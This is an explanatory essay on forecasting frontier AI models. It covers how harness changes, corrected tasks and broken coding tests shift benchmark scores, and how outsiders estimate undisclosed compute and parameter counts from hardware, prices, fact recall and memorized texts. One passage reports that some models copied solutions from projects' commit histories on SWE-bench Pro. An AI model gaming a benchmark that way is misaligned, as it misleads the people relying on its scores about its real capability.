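# Forecasting the scale and performance of frontier AI models when the measurements change

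## Scale, performance and the ways their measurement changes

Forecasts about frontier AI models, the strongest general-purpose models at a given date, concern their scale and performance. Scale is the size of what went into a model. Its main component is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The other usual component is the number of parameters, the numbers inside the model that training sets. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, the fragment of text that a model reads or writes at one step, so its total parameter count overstates the work it does per token. Performance is what a model does when people test or use it, whether they score it or judge it by eye. Most published performance figures come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules,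 used to compare models.

A forecaster can be right about scale and wrong about performance. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score per model, called the Epoch Capabilities Index. It estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering) came out, compared with 6 points a year for models without that training. Part of the difference may still be due to compute, since training a model to reason uses compute too, and Epoch AI claims only that the speed-up roughly coincides with the new training methods. Still, someone who had projected the size of training runs perfectly but used the older trend to predict performance would probably have guessed too low. Errors about scale are harder to catch. For example, the tables in *GPT-6 Astra*,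 OpenAI's launch post for its flagship model of September 2026, compare scores on about forty tests but don't list compute or parameters.

The kind of uncertainty also depends on whether the model already exists. Astra has a definite number of parameters, which OpenAI knows and outsiders can only estimate from indirect evidence. Better evidence could in principle remove the error in their estimates. Someone forecasting an unfinished model has to guess both what developers will decide to do and what will result, so the forecast stays uncertain until the model appears, and the test may have changed by then.

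A forecast needs a resolution, meaning the outcome against which it is later scored and the rule for establishing that outcome. Over many resolved forecasts, one can check calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A calibrated forecaster's 80% intervals contain the outcome about 80% of the time. Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, a play-money market on a mathematics benchmark that Epoch AI runs, shows how much the rule can affect a forecast's score. In May 2026 its traders put 57% on a best score between 60% and 80% by the end of the year, and 4% on a score of 90% or more. Under the rule, if Epoch released an updated version of comparable difficulty, the question would resolve on the update. Epoch released one within weeks, and by September a model had scored 97.6% on it. The traders may have underrated the models, or they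 may have judged them about right on the original test, which Epoch then replaced.

### One model, two harnesses

Those two explanations can be pulled apart with a little notation. Write S(m, t) for the score of model m on test t, where t covers everything except the model: the tasks, the scoring rule, the limit on tokens and the harness. A harness is the software around a model during a test, which supplies tools, memory and retries. Suppose a report sets a new model on a new test beside an old model on an old test. Then

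S(m₂, t₂) − S(m₁, t₁) = [S(m₂, t₁) − S(m₁, t₁)] + [S(m₂, t₂) − S(m₂, t₁)]

The left-hand bracket is the change in capability, as measured by the old test. The right-hand bracket is the change in the test, with the model held constant. An observed change in score is therefore the sum of a change in capability, a change in the test, and noise. Separating the first two requires S(m₂, t₁), the new model's score on the old test, but often nobody publishes it.

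ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, and its scores compare the number of actions a model takes with a human baseline. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* on the day of Astra's launch, giving the model's best score with each of two harnesses. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it writes down. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The higher score cost about $19,000 to produce, and the lower one about $26,000.

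OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.8% with the Standard harness. Many reports compared that score with Astra's 99.9%, and TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage did too. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a large gain of 54.9 points. The other 37.2 points of the apparent 92.1-point gain came from the change of harness.

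The harness's effect on scores varies, so one cannot correct for it by subtracting a fixed number of points. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the company's July investigation of Sol's poor results. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When the reasoning was kept and old messages were condensed instead of deleted, Sol's score on the public games rose 25 points, from 13.3% to 38.3%. Astra's gain depends on how much reasoning the tester allows. It is about 36 points at the maximum setting and about 80 at the low one, according to ARC Prize's table. How much of a score difference is attributed to the model and how much to the test therefore depends on which model one holds constant.

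ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as the fair way to compare models from different developers, and argues that a future general intelligence should be able to manage with it. OpenAI recommends the settings that match its products. Neither position seems wrong to me, because forecasting trends requires using one harness throughout, while a forecast of what customers will get needs something like OpenAI's settings. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now distinguishes the two conditions.

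### A corrected task set

FrontierMath, the benchmark in the Manifold question, consists of original problems whose answers a program can check, and Tier 4 holds the hardest of them. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the version of 12 June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the original 350 problems. Epoch corrected 135 and removed 12, leaving 338. Of the 50 problems in Tier 4, it corrected 12 and removed 7.

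In benchmark scores, a problem with a wrong answer key looks the same as a very hard problem. In October 2025, Epoch AI pooled many runs of many models and concluded that less than 70% of FrontierMath was within reach of the models of the day. Nobody could tell at the time how much of the remainder was difficult mathematics and how much was mistakes in the benchmark.

The correction also raised the scores of strong models more than those of weak ones. If every solver lost the point on each of the 19 faulty Tier 4 problems, one who could answer every problem correctly would have scored about 62% on the old set, while a model that could solve almost none would have lost almost nothing. GPT-5 Pro, a rough example of a weak model here, scored 13% on the old problems in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and 20% on the new ones in Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2*. These two scores are not strictly comparable,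 because Epoch did the earlier run by hand in a web app and, in January 2026, re-graded one old problem in GPT-5 Pro's favour.

For the strongest models, the gap could be several times larger. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reported 39.6% on the old Tier 4 for GPT-5.5 Pro in April. Seven weeks later, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported 88% on the new Tier 4 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Some of that 48-point difference reflects better mathematics, but the two figures alone can't show how much, because they come from different models and different problem sets. Epoch found that models ranked similarly on both versions but all scored higher on the new one. The correction therefore affected forecasts of which model would lead much less than forecasts of the leader's score.

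### Two coding benchmarks lose their standing

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real bug reports and requests from open-source Python projects. The model writes a fix, and the fix must pass tests that the model cannot see. OpenAI assembled the set in 2024, after engineers reviewed 1,699 candidates to remove unfair ones. In the six months to February 2026, the record score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the dataset.

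Engineers reviewed the 138 problems that an older model, o3, had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and found material flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests require a detail that the task never mentions. In one case, the tests import a function named "get_annotation", so a correct fix that uses another name fails. Other tests check for fixes to bugs that the task description leaves out. The flawed problems make up about 82 of the full 500, which would put the highest score a model could fairly earn near 84%, not far above the record. Much of the apparent slowdown may therefore have occurred because few fair problems were left to solve.

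There was an error in the other direction as well. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could each reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem text, for certain tasks, which means that they had met some of the material in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve. Faulty tests held scores down while leaked answers pushed them up, and nobody has a good figure for the net effect. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended another, SWE-bench Pro. Epoch had earlier estimated an error rate of only 5–10%; Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* keeps the results available under the label "Flawed". (Epoch's own series has a break in it too: an upgrade of its harness, environments and token limits in February 2026 raised scores significantly.)

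The replacement, SWE-bench Pro, lasted less than a year. Frontier models' scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and then OpenAI audited that set too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review by AI agents under human supervision found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by software engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation of the benchmark.

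If 30% of the tasks are broken and models pass 80% of all tasks, then at least about a tenth of the benchmark must be both broken and passed. This is partly because some tests check so little that they accept incomplete fixes. Copying may also contribute. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that the analysis firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after it found some models copying solutions from the projects' commit histories. The rise of 57 points therefore includes some progress and some leakage, and a trend line through it would extrapolate both.

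Both audits came when the record score was about 80%. Two cases are weak evidence, but the pattern makes sense because people start to inspect the remaining failures once few remain. Anyone forecasting when scores on either benchmark would reach 95% should have given substantial probability to the possibility that people would stop trusting the benchmark first.

### Saturation

A benchmark saturates when the best models score so near its maximum that it no longer separates them. As this happens, how much capability a point represents changes, even if nobody alters the test.

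Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose from near zero to near the maximum in about 14 months. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records a score of 2% for Grok 4 in July 2025, in a run where API errors affected 8 of the 48 private problems. GPT-5 Pro set a record of 13% that autumn. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* then reported 31% for GPT-5.2 Pro, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. After the correction, Fable 5 scored 88% in June 2026 and Astra scored 97.6% in September, solving 40 of the 41 private problems that remain. Epoch's table now shows a best score of 100%.

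Leaked answers were a problem for SWE-bench Verified, but evidence from before the correction suggests that they did not inflate OpenAI's scores on FrontierMath. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the old Tier 4, yet its models did better on the problems that Epoch had held back. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 18% of the problems OpenAI could see and 50% of those it couldn't, and GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% and 55%. The samples are tiny, but training on the visible problems should have produced the opposite gap.

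Epoch AI models the score p on each benchmark as a logistic (S-shaped) function of general capability, so scores flatten near the top. The slope of the curve is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a score of 50% and about 0.023 at 97.6%. The same gain in capability therefore moves the score less than a tenth as much at 97.6% as at 50%. On a set of 41 problems, each problem is worth 2.4 points, so such a small change is hard to distinguish from noise. A flat leading score at this level gives a forecaster almost no information about whether the models have stopped improving.

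Benchmark owners respond with harder tests, and scores start low again. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* introduced a set of 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each one in a formal language that a computer can check, on a budget of $300 per problem. Astra scored 3% on this set and 97.6% on Tier 4, and anyone who wants to extend the Tier 4 record past September 2026 has to connect the two scores.

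## Estimating the compute and parameter counts of undisclosed models

Epoch AI's database of notable models includes estimates of training compute for some models whose developers never disclosed it. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains how staff make these estimates from the hardware, the architecture and training data, or the model's test scores.

### Chips, parameters and scores

The hardware route multiplies four quantities:

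training compute = number of chips × training time × peak speed per chip × utilization

Utilization is the share of the chips' theoretical speed that a training run achieves. Large runs typically reach 30–50%, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory and from one another.

ImageGPT, an OpenAI image model from 2020, makes a good worked example because OpenAI revealed so little about it. The company wrote that the large version had trained for roughly 2,500 V100-days, a V100-day being one day's work by one Nvidia V100 chip. Epoch AI assumed that a major company in 2020 would have used 16-bit numbers, for which the V100's peak speed is 125 × 10¹² FLOP per second, and it assumed a utilization of 0.3. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the estimate is

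2,500 × (125 × 10¹² FLOP/s) × 0.3 × 86,400 s = 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

If the true utilization was 0.5, the estimate rises by two thirds, to 1.35 × 10²². A wrong guess about the number format can cause a larger error. MedBERT, for example, was trained for a week on a single V100, but the paper reports neither the arithmetic precision nor whether training used the chip's faster tensor cores. Epoch AI estimates that this missing information could change the compute estimate by a factor of four.

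Epoch AI also counts every operation equally, regardless of precision. A developer that switches to a lower-precision format with a higher peak speed will therefore show more FLOP per chip-day on the same hardware. Such switches may account for some of the growth in a long series of compute estimates.

The second route counts the arithmetic directly. For a dense language model, in which every parameter works on every token, the usual approximation is

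training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

where a token that the model sees twice counts twice. As a token passes forward through the network, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, costs about twice as much and adds four more. For a mixture-of-experts model, the formula takes only the active parameters. Epoch AI prefers this route wherever it has enough detail, because it requires no guess about utilization.

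The approximation is fairly close to a full count. Epoch AI counted the operations in each layer of the original transformer, the 2017 model from *Attention Is All You Need*, and found 3.1 × 10⁸ per token for a forward pass. The training run covered 7.5 billion tokens, so with the backward pass the total is about 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. With the reported 213 million parameters, the approximation gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸, which is 38% too high. Most of the excess comes from about 62 million parameters in the embedding tables, where the model looks values up instead of multiplying them. Without those, the approximation gives 6.8 × 10¹⁸. This error shrinks as models grow, because the tables make up a much smaller share of a very large model.

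Both routes need facts that frontier developers tend not to disclose. The third needs only the undisclosed model's test scores. For each of many benchmarks, one fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using many models whose compute is known. Each curve then gives the compute that would normally produce the undisclosed model's score. Epoch AI checks whether the estimates stay reasonable when it leaves out some of the scores, and where possible it combines the estimates with what it knows about the developer's resources.

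Near saturation, the curve is flat, so a small error in the score becomes a large error in the estimated compute. The method also assumes that the unknown model used compute about as efficiently as the models on the curve. For the leading language models of 2024, Epoch AI therefore fitted its curves only to models at least roughly as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. A developer with better data or training methods will still appear to have used more compute than it did. The method would thus overestimate the compute of a model like GPT-5, which apparently took a smaller training run than GPT-4.5.

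Researchers who study how compute affects scores have to leave out compute estimates that were inferred from scores. Suppose someone fits a curve to twenty models, uses it to estimate the compute of ten more from their scores, and then plots all thirty. The ten new points lie on or near the curve because their compute was estimated from it, so the relationship looks tighter than the evidence warrants. If those ten models were unusually efficient, the plot wouldn't show it. Epoch AI records the estimation method for each model so that users can filter out these estimates.

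### How wide the error bands are

Epoch AI gives each model one of three labels, each representing a 90% confidence interval. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 in either direction, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of 31. The widest interval spans almost a factor of 1,000 from bottom to top. The label covers compute, parameters and dataset size and reflects the least certain of them, so a model with a well-established compute figure can still have a low-confidence label.

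An estimate still counts as Confident if only the utilization is unknown, since its plausible range is narrow. MedBERT is rated Likely because its precision is unreported. GPT-4 is rated Speculative because OpenAI never disclosed the training time or the hardware, so Epoch AI had to estimate both roughly from secondhand reports.

Ordinary imprecision in those reports would hardly explain such a wide band. If the number of chips and the training time were each uncertain by a factor of 3, and utilization were between 0.3 and 0.5, independent errors would make the product uncertain by a factor of about 5. Even if every error went the same way, the product would be off by less than a factor of 12. A factor of 31 makes more sense as an allowance for the reports themselves being wrong, for example because a source described a different training run or passed on an early plan.

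If the largest training runs grew fourfold a year, an error of a factor of 3 in a model's estimated compute would shift it by about ten months along the trend, and a factor of 31 would shift it by two and a half years. A single Speculative model at the end of a series is therefore weak evidence of whether growth has recently sped up or slowed down.

Data-center figures can lower the upper end of the estimated range. Epoch AI's formula for the power that a training run draws can be used in reverse to estimate how many chips a site could run. The formula multiplies each chip's own power by 1.82 for the surrounding server equipment and by 1.08 (the 2025 value) for cooling and other overheads. An Nvidia H100 is rated at 700 watts, so it needs about 1,380 watts in total, and a one-gigawatt site could run about 727,000 of them. If each chip peaked at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a 90-day training run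 using the whole site at 40% utilization would take about 2.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

This is a ceiling for that hardware and that length of run, and more efficient chips or a second site would raise it. Developers also use their chips for experiments and serving customers, and a 45-day run on half the site would use only a quarter as much compute. For a Speculative estimate centred on 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the band extends up to 1.6 × 10²⁸, but the ceiling would rule out everything more than about five times the central value. Spending figures also give a ceiling, but a looser one, because one must first guess how much of the money bought chips and when those chips came into use.

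### Parameter counts from price and speed

A model's speed sets a limit on its active parameters. To produce a token for one user, the chips have to read every active parameter from memory, so

active parameters × bytes per parameter × tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth

Suppose a provider delivers 100 tokens per second on a group of chips that together read 24 terabytes per second, and stores each parameter in one byte. The model can then have at most 240 billion active parameters. The limit doubles if each parameter is stored in half a byte. It also rises if a small model drafts several tokens at once and the large one checks them in a single pass. Outsiders usually can't see any of these choices.

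Price gives a similar estimate. Generating each token takes arithmetic and chip time, both of which grow with the active parameters, and the price presumably covers the provider's cost. But that cost also depends on how many users' requests the provider processes together, and the price includes an unknown profit margin. A cheap model might be small, or large and sold at a loss. Both speed and price are weak evidence of how many parameters a mixture-of-experts model leaves idle.

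Bojie Li, the chief scientist of the AI assistant company Pine AI, argued that these unknowns make such estimates wrong by more than a factor of two. He proposed measuring how many obscure facts the model can recall, because a provider's hardware and prices don't affect that.

### Counting obscure facts

Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates a model's parameter count from the facts it knows. A model can work out the answer to an arithmetic problem, but it must have stored a fact like the founding year of a small university. Each parameter can hold only a limited amount of information, so knowing more of these facts requires more parameters. Converting facts directly into a parameter count would require knowing how many bits a parameter holds, and published estimates range from 1.4 to 3.6, so Li instead calibrated the test on models of known size.

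He assembled 1,400 questions, 200 in each of seven tiers of obscurity. The easy ones, such as the capital of Portugal, mostly came from GPT-5. The hard ones came from Wikidata, an open database of facts, and from records of computer scientists' publications. One question in the fourth tier asks when National Pingtung University of Education was founded. Others name a little-known researcher and ask for the person's subfield and one paper, system, institution or co-author.

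Six "landmark" models determined the tiers. A question went into a given tier if that tier's landmark answered it correctly and the next smaller landmark did not. Questions that none of the six answered correctly went into the seventh tier. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the landmark for the sixth tier, so it did extremely well on that tier by construction, and the April 2026 version of the paper estimated its size at an implausible 41 trillion parameters.

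In that version, a correct answer earned one point, a refusal nothing, and a wrong answer lost a point. Researcher questions also allowed half a point for the right subfield without supporting evidence. A model's accuracy A was the average of its seven tier scores. Across 89 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, Li fitted the line

A = 0.147 × log₁₀(N) + 0.132

where N is the number of parameters in billions. Each tenfold increase in size adds 14.7 percentage points. To estimate the size of a closed model, one solves for N:

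N = 10^((A − 0.132) / 0.147)

GPT-5.5 scored 71.9%, so the exponent is (0.719 − 0.132) / 0.147 = 3.99, and N is about 9,800 billion, or 9.8 trillion parameters. The published figure was 9.7 trillion, and the difference is due to rounding. Li gave a 90% interval of 3.2 to 29 trillion.

In the last step, a difference of one percentage point in accuracy changes the estimated size by 17%, and a difference of ten points changes it almost fivefold. The estimate is also six times the size of the largest model on the calibration line, so a small error in the line's slope can produce a large error in the estimate.

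### The replication

The 9.7 trillion figure spread on Twitter. Benjamin and Lawrence then reran Li's code and found two problems that affected the result, as they report in *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"* (2026).

The first was a floor of zero on the scores, which Li's code applied even though he had written that he left negative scores alone. Small models tend to guess when they don't know an answer, and the penalty for wrong answers pushes their scores on the hard tiers below zero. Benjamin and Lawrence found that models with under a billion parameters averaged about 0.05 with the floor and −0.39 without it. The average for models above 500 billion fell only from 0.57 to 0.51.

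The floor narrowed the accuracy gap between small and large models, so each point of accuracy seemed to stand for more parameters. A ten-point lead implied a model 4.8 times as large with the floor and 2.3 times as large without it. GPT-5.5 scored well above most of the open models, so the floor inflated its parameter estimate the most.

The second problem was that some questions were ambiguous or wrong. Benjamin and Lawrence flagged 131 of the 1,400, or 9.4%. About a quarter of the researcher questions were about someone who shared a name with another well-cited researcher. Another question asked which country Cape Simpson is in. The expected answer was "Greenland", but Alaska and Antarctica each have a Cape Simpson too.

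With the floor and the flagged questions removed, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. The floor seems to have mattered much more than the questions. Without the model's extended reasoning, the original estimate was 8.8 trillion. Removing only the floor lowered it to 1.9 trillion, and removing the flagged questions accounted for most of the remaining drop.

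It is less clear that removing the floor was the right correction. With the floor, size explained 92% of the variation in the open models' scores. Without it, size explained only 82%, and the typical 90% interval widened from a factor of 3.0 to 5.7. That is a reasonable argument for keeping the floor, but a good fit below 1.6 trillion parameters doesn't show which line is right at 5 or 10 trillion. Kimi K2.5, a large model known to have 1.04 trillion parameters, favours the correction. The original method estimated its size at 3.1 trillion and the corrected one at 0.68 trillion. However, its score was already inflated because it was a landmark model. Benjamin and Lawrence don't recommend using their 1.5 trillion as an estimate. They treat the gap between the two numbers as evidence that the method is unreliable for closed models.

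### Li's reply

Li accepted the criticism. He explained that AI agents had produced the paper, code, questions and website in about four days, and that nobody had reviewed the work before he posted it. He then published the estimates that other reasonable settings would have given. The table shows these estimates in trillions of parameters. "Fit" is R², the share of the variation in the open models' scores that size explains.

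| Open models used | Penalty for a wrong answer | Floor | Fit | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 89 | 0 | no effect | 0.908 | 7.6 | 1.7 | 15.1 |
| All 89 | 0.5 | yes | 0.920 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 26.7 |
| All 89 | 0.5 | no | 0.878 | 3.1 | 1.8 | 8.6 |
| All 89 (as published) | 1 | yes | 0.917 | 8.8 | 3.6 | 40.8 |
| All 89 | 1 | no | 0.784 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 6.4 |
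| 37 mixture-of-experts | 0 | no effect | 0.673 | 10.4 | 2.0 | 22.1 |
| 37 mixture-of-experts | 0.5 | yes | 0.777 | 8.4 | 2.9 | 26.9 |
| 37 mixture-of-experts | 0.5 | no | 0.826 | 4.2 | 2.3 | 12.3 |
| 37 mixture-of-experts | 1 | yes | 0.792 | 7.8 | 3.4 | 33.2 |
| 37 mixture-of-experts | 1 | no | 0.802 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 9.1 |

The estimates for GPT-5.5 run from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters. Li said that he had chosen his settings to maximize the fit, but the result depends on which models are used to judge the fit. The best fit among all 89 models gives 8.3 trillion, while the best fit among the 37 mixture-of-experts models, which may resemble GPT-5.5 more closely, gives 4.2 trillion. The comparison between developers is also unstable, with GPT-5.5 appearing more than five times as large as Claude Opus 4.7 in one row and the same size in another.

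Li conceded that he should have reported a range instead of a single number, and that the method can't yet reliably estimate the size of closed models.

Li later revised *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*. The current version does not penalize wrong answers, so the floor no longer matters. It uses 93 open models and the 1,311 questions that passed a new check for ambiguity. It now estimates that GPT-5.5 has about 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. The estimate in the first row of the table uses the same scoring rule but is 7.6 trillion, so the changes to the questions and the calibration models must also affect the result. Li states that his interval is wider than that of the price-and-speed estimates he had set out to improve on.

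To test the new version, Li left out each open model in turn and estimated its size from the others. The typical error was a factor of 1.5, and 86% of the estimates were within a factor of 3. Some estimates were much further off. The method put Nvidia's Nemotron-70B at about 490 billion parameters, seven times too large, and Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion, at about 18 billion.

### Refusals and the claims that survived

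The sizes of closed models are also harder to estimate because some models decline to answer when uncertain. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% on the revised test, and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. On the fifth tier, the older model refused 15% of the questions and the newer one refused 85%. On the calibration line, that 21.5-point gap corresponds to a 22-fold difference in size. Sonnet 4 might be somewhat smaller than its predecessor, but most of the estimated difference is probably due to its more frequent refusals. Li therefore treats estimates for models that refuse often as lower bounds.

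A penalty for wrong answers would raise the parameter estimates for cautious models, but it would also change the ranking. With no penalty, GPT-4.1, which almost never refuses, is estimated at 2.2 trillion parameters and Claude Opus 4.7 at 0.54 trillion. With a penalty of two points per wrong answer, the estimates are 1.3 trillion for GPT-4.1 and 1.5 trillion for Claude Opus 4.7.

Benjamin and Lawrence replicated several of Li's findings about open models. They confirmed that knowledge of obscure facts rises steadily with the logarithm of the parameter count, with a slope of about 0.15 in every reasonable subset they tried.

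Benjamin and Lawrence also confirmed that models of a given size haven't become better at recalling obscure facts over time. Earlier work had proposed a "densing law", which holds that capability per parameter doubles every three to four months. If the law applied to obscure facts, accuracy at a fixed size should rise by more than a point a month, but Li's estimate was close to zero and stayed there under every variation in the replication. Benjamin and Lawrence add that the densing law was never claimed to cover this kind of recall, so Li hadn't refuted it in general.

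On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, open models of a fixed size have gained about two points a month, according to Li's analysis. Anyone estimating size from GPQA scores would therefore mistake better training for more parameters. Epoch AI's score-based compute estimates could be wrong for the same reason. Factual recall is a more stable measure of size, at least as long as developers keep training their models on obscure text. If they stopped because such facts have little commercial value, new models would appear smaller than they are.

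The third surviving claim is that a mixture-of-experts model's total parameter count predicts its factual recall better than its active parameter count does. The original paper reported an R² of 0.79 for total parameters and 0.51 for active parameters, but part of that gap is an artefact of the narrow range of the models' active counts. The typical error in the estimated size was only 13% larger with active parameters. Benjamin and Lawrence found further support for the claim in a model with about 600 billion total parameters and 37 billion active, which recalls about as many facts as a dense model with 600 billion.

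### Lower bounds from memorized books

Nikolić took nearly the opposite approach to Li's in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (May 2026). He tested how well models had memorized 37 texts that almost every developer must have included in its training data, among them *Hamlet*, the Bible and the US Constitution. He gave each model 4 to 24 consecutive words from a random place in a text and asked for the next one. Larger models did better. Every model has presumably been trained on these texts many times, so differences in training data should matter less than they do for obscure facts.

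Nikolić checked this assumption by ranking the texts by how well each of 56 models remembered them. The rankings agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.91 between pairs of models. For four recent and obscure works, the average correlation was only 0.43.

He then made two estimates for each model. For the first, he compressed a model's accuracies, which vary with the text and the length of the passage, into a single index z by principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted combination along which the models differ most. For 19 dense open models from 8 to 405 billion parameters, the relation between the index and size was

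parameters in billions = 41.18 × e^(0.62z)

When he left out one model at a time, every estimate was within a factor of two of the true value, so he halved the estimate to get a lower bound.

The second compared the unknown model directly with a dense model of known size. If the unknown model had memorized the texts significantly better, Nikolić inferred that it was larger. He treated all the measurements from one text as a single block, since a model that happens to have memorized *Moby Dick* well will do well on it at every passage length. Among models of known size, about 90% of the inferences that one model was larger were correct. He took the higher of the two results as the final lower bound.

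The lower bounds held for all 16 open mixture-of-experts models he tried them on, which is encouraging. The true sizes were often much larger, but the margin was sometimes small. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro has a trillion parameters, and its bound was 111 billion. WizardLM-2 has 176 billion, and its bound was 151 billion. That bound held only because he had halved the original estimate of 302 billion.

For closed models, Nikolić estimated lower bounds of 433 billion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6, 405 billion for both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, and 111 billion for GPT-5.4. The repeated 405 billion figure reflects a limit of the method, because the largest dense models available for comparison are that size.

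He also reads the results as evidence that OpenAI stopped increasing its parameter counts, since GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 all have a bound of 111 billion. This seems too strong, because four open models in his own tests had the same bound, and their true sizes ranged from 397 billion to a trillion. The three OpenAI models could differ just as much.

The two methods give compatible sizes for all of these models. For example, Nikolić's lower bound of 111 billion parameters for GPT-5.4 is consistent with Li's revised estimate of 1.1 trillion. But the methods rank some models differently. Li's revised figures are 2.2 trillion for GPT-4.1 and 1.6 trillion for Claude Opus 4.6, while Nikolić's estimates before halving are 122 billion and 866 billion. Refusals could have lowered Li's estimate for Opus. Nikolić warns that his method would underestimate a model trained not to reproduce well-known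 texts, perhaps for copyright reasons. Nobody outside the companies can tell which of these distortions affected the estimates, or whether both did.

Even a good parameter estimate would leave the training compute uncertain. Both memory tests estimate total parameters, but the compute formula multiplies 6 by the number of active parameters and the number of training tokens. Among the open mixture-of-experts models in Nikolić's tests whose names give both total and active parameters, the active share runs from about 4% to 16%. If GPT-5.5 is a mixture-of-experts model with an active share in that range, and its total is within Li's interval of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters, it has between 56 billion and 2.4 trillion active parameters. The upper figure is more than 40 times the lower one, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed the number of training tokens either.

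## How well scale predicts performance

Even an exact figure for training compute is not enough to predict a model's benchmark score. Forecasters usually work in two steps, first predicting the model's loss from its compute and then predicting the score from the loss. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model gives the correct next token a probability p, its loss on that token is −ln p, which is 0 when p is 1 and about 0.69 when p is 0.5. The first step has usually been accurate as long as the developer keeps its training method fixed, and most of the problems arise in the second.

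### From compute to loss

Loss falls as a power law in compute, towards a floor:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is training compute, b is negative, and c is the loss that no amount of compute removes, because text is partly unpredictable. If b were −0.05, each tenfold increase in compute would cut the remaining removable loss by about 11%.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an early public test of this formula on a frontier model. OpenAI fitted the curve to models trained in the same way with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, and without using partial results, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on internal code that was not in the training data. The actual loss appears to fall on the curve in the report's chart, but OpenAI gives no numerical error.

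The constants a, b and c depend on the training method, so they change when a developer changes its data or architecture. Loss also depends on the balance between parameters and training tokens, though small departures from the best balance do little harm. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta used small experiments to estimate the best model size for its compute budget at 402 billion parameters, and settled on 405 billion because the loss hardly changes near the optimum. Larger departures are common because a smaller model trained on more tokens is cheaper to run, although its loss is higher than the same training compute could have achieved.

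### From loss to a score

OpenAI also predicted how well GPT-4 would write short Python functions in HumanEval, a set of coding problems, using models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The formula was another power law:

−average of ln(pass rate) = αC^(−k)

OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them, and registered its predictions before training finished. It reports that the predictions were very accurate for the third-easiest group and nearly as accurate for the others, except the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted. It again gives no figures for the prediction errors.

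This was easier than predicting the headline score. Small models almost never solve the hardest problems, so nobody can estimate their pass rates on those problems, even though a sudden improvement there would be the most surprising. The predicted quantity was also the average logarithm of the pass rate rather than the usual score. Suppose a model passes one problem 90% of the time and another 10%. Its average pass rate is 50%, but the average natural logarithm is −1.20, which corresponds to a pass rate of 30%. Many different scores are compatible with the same average logarithm.

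GPT-4 also broke at least one trend. A contest had collected tasks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones. On one of these tasks, Hindsight Neglect, GPT-4 reversed the decline, although extrapolating from the smaller models would have predicted a further decline.

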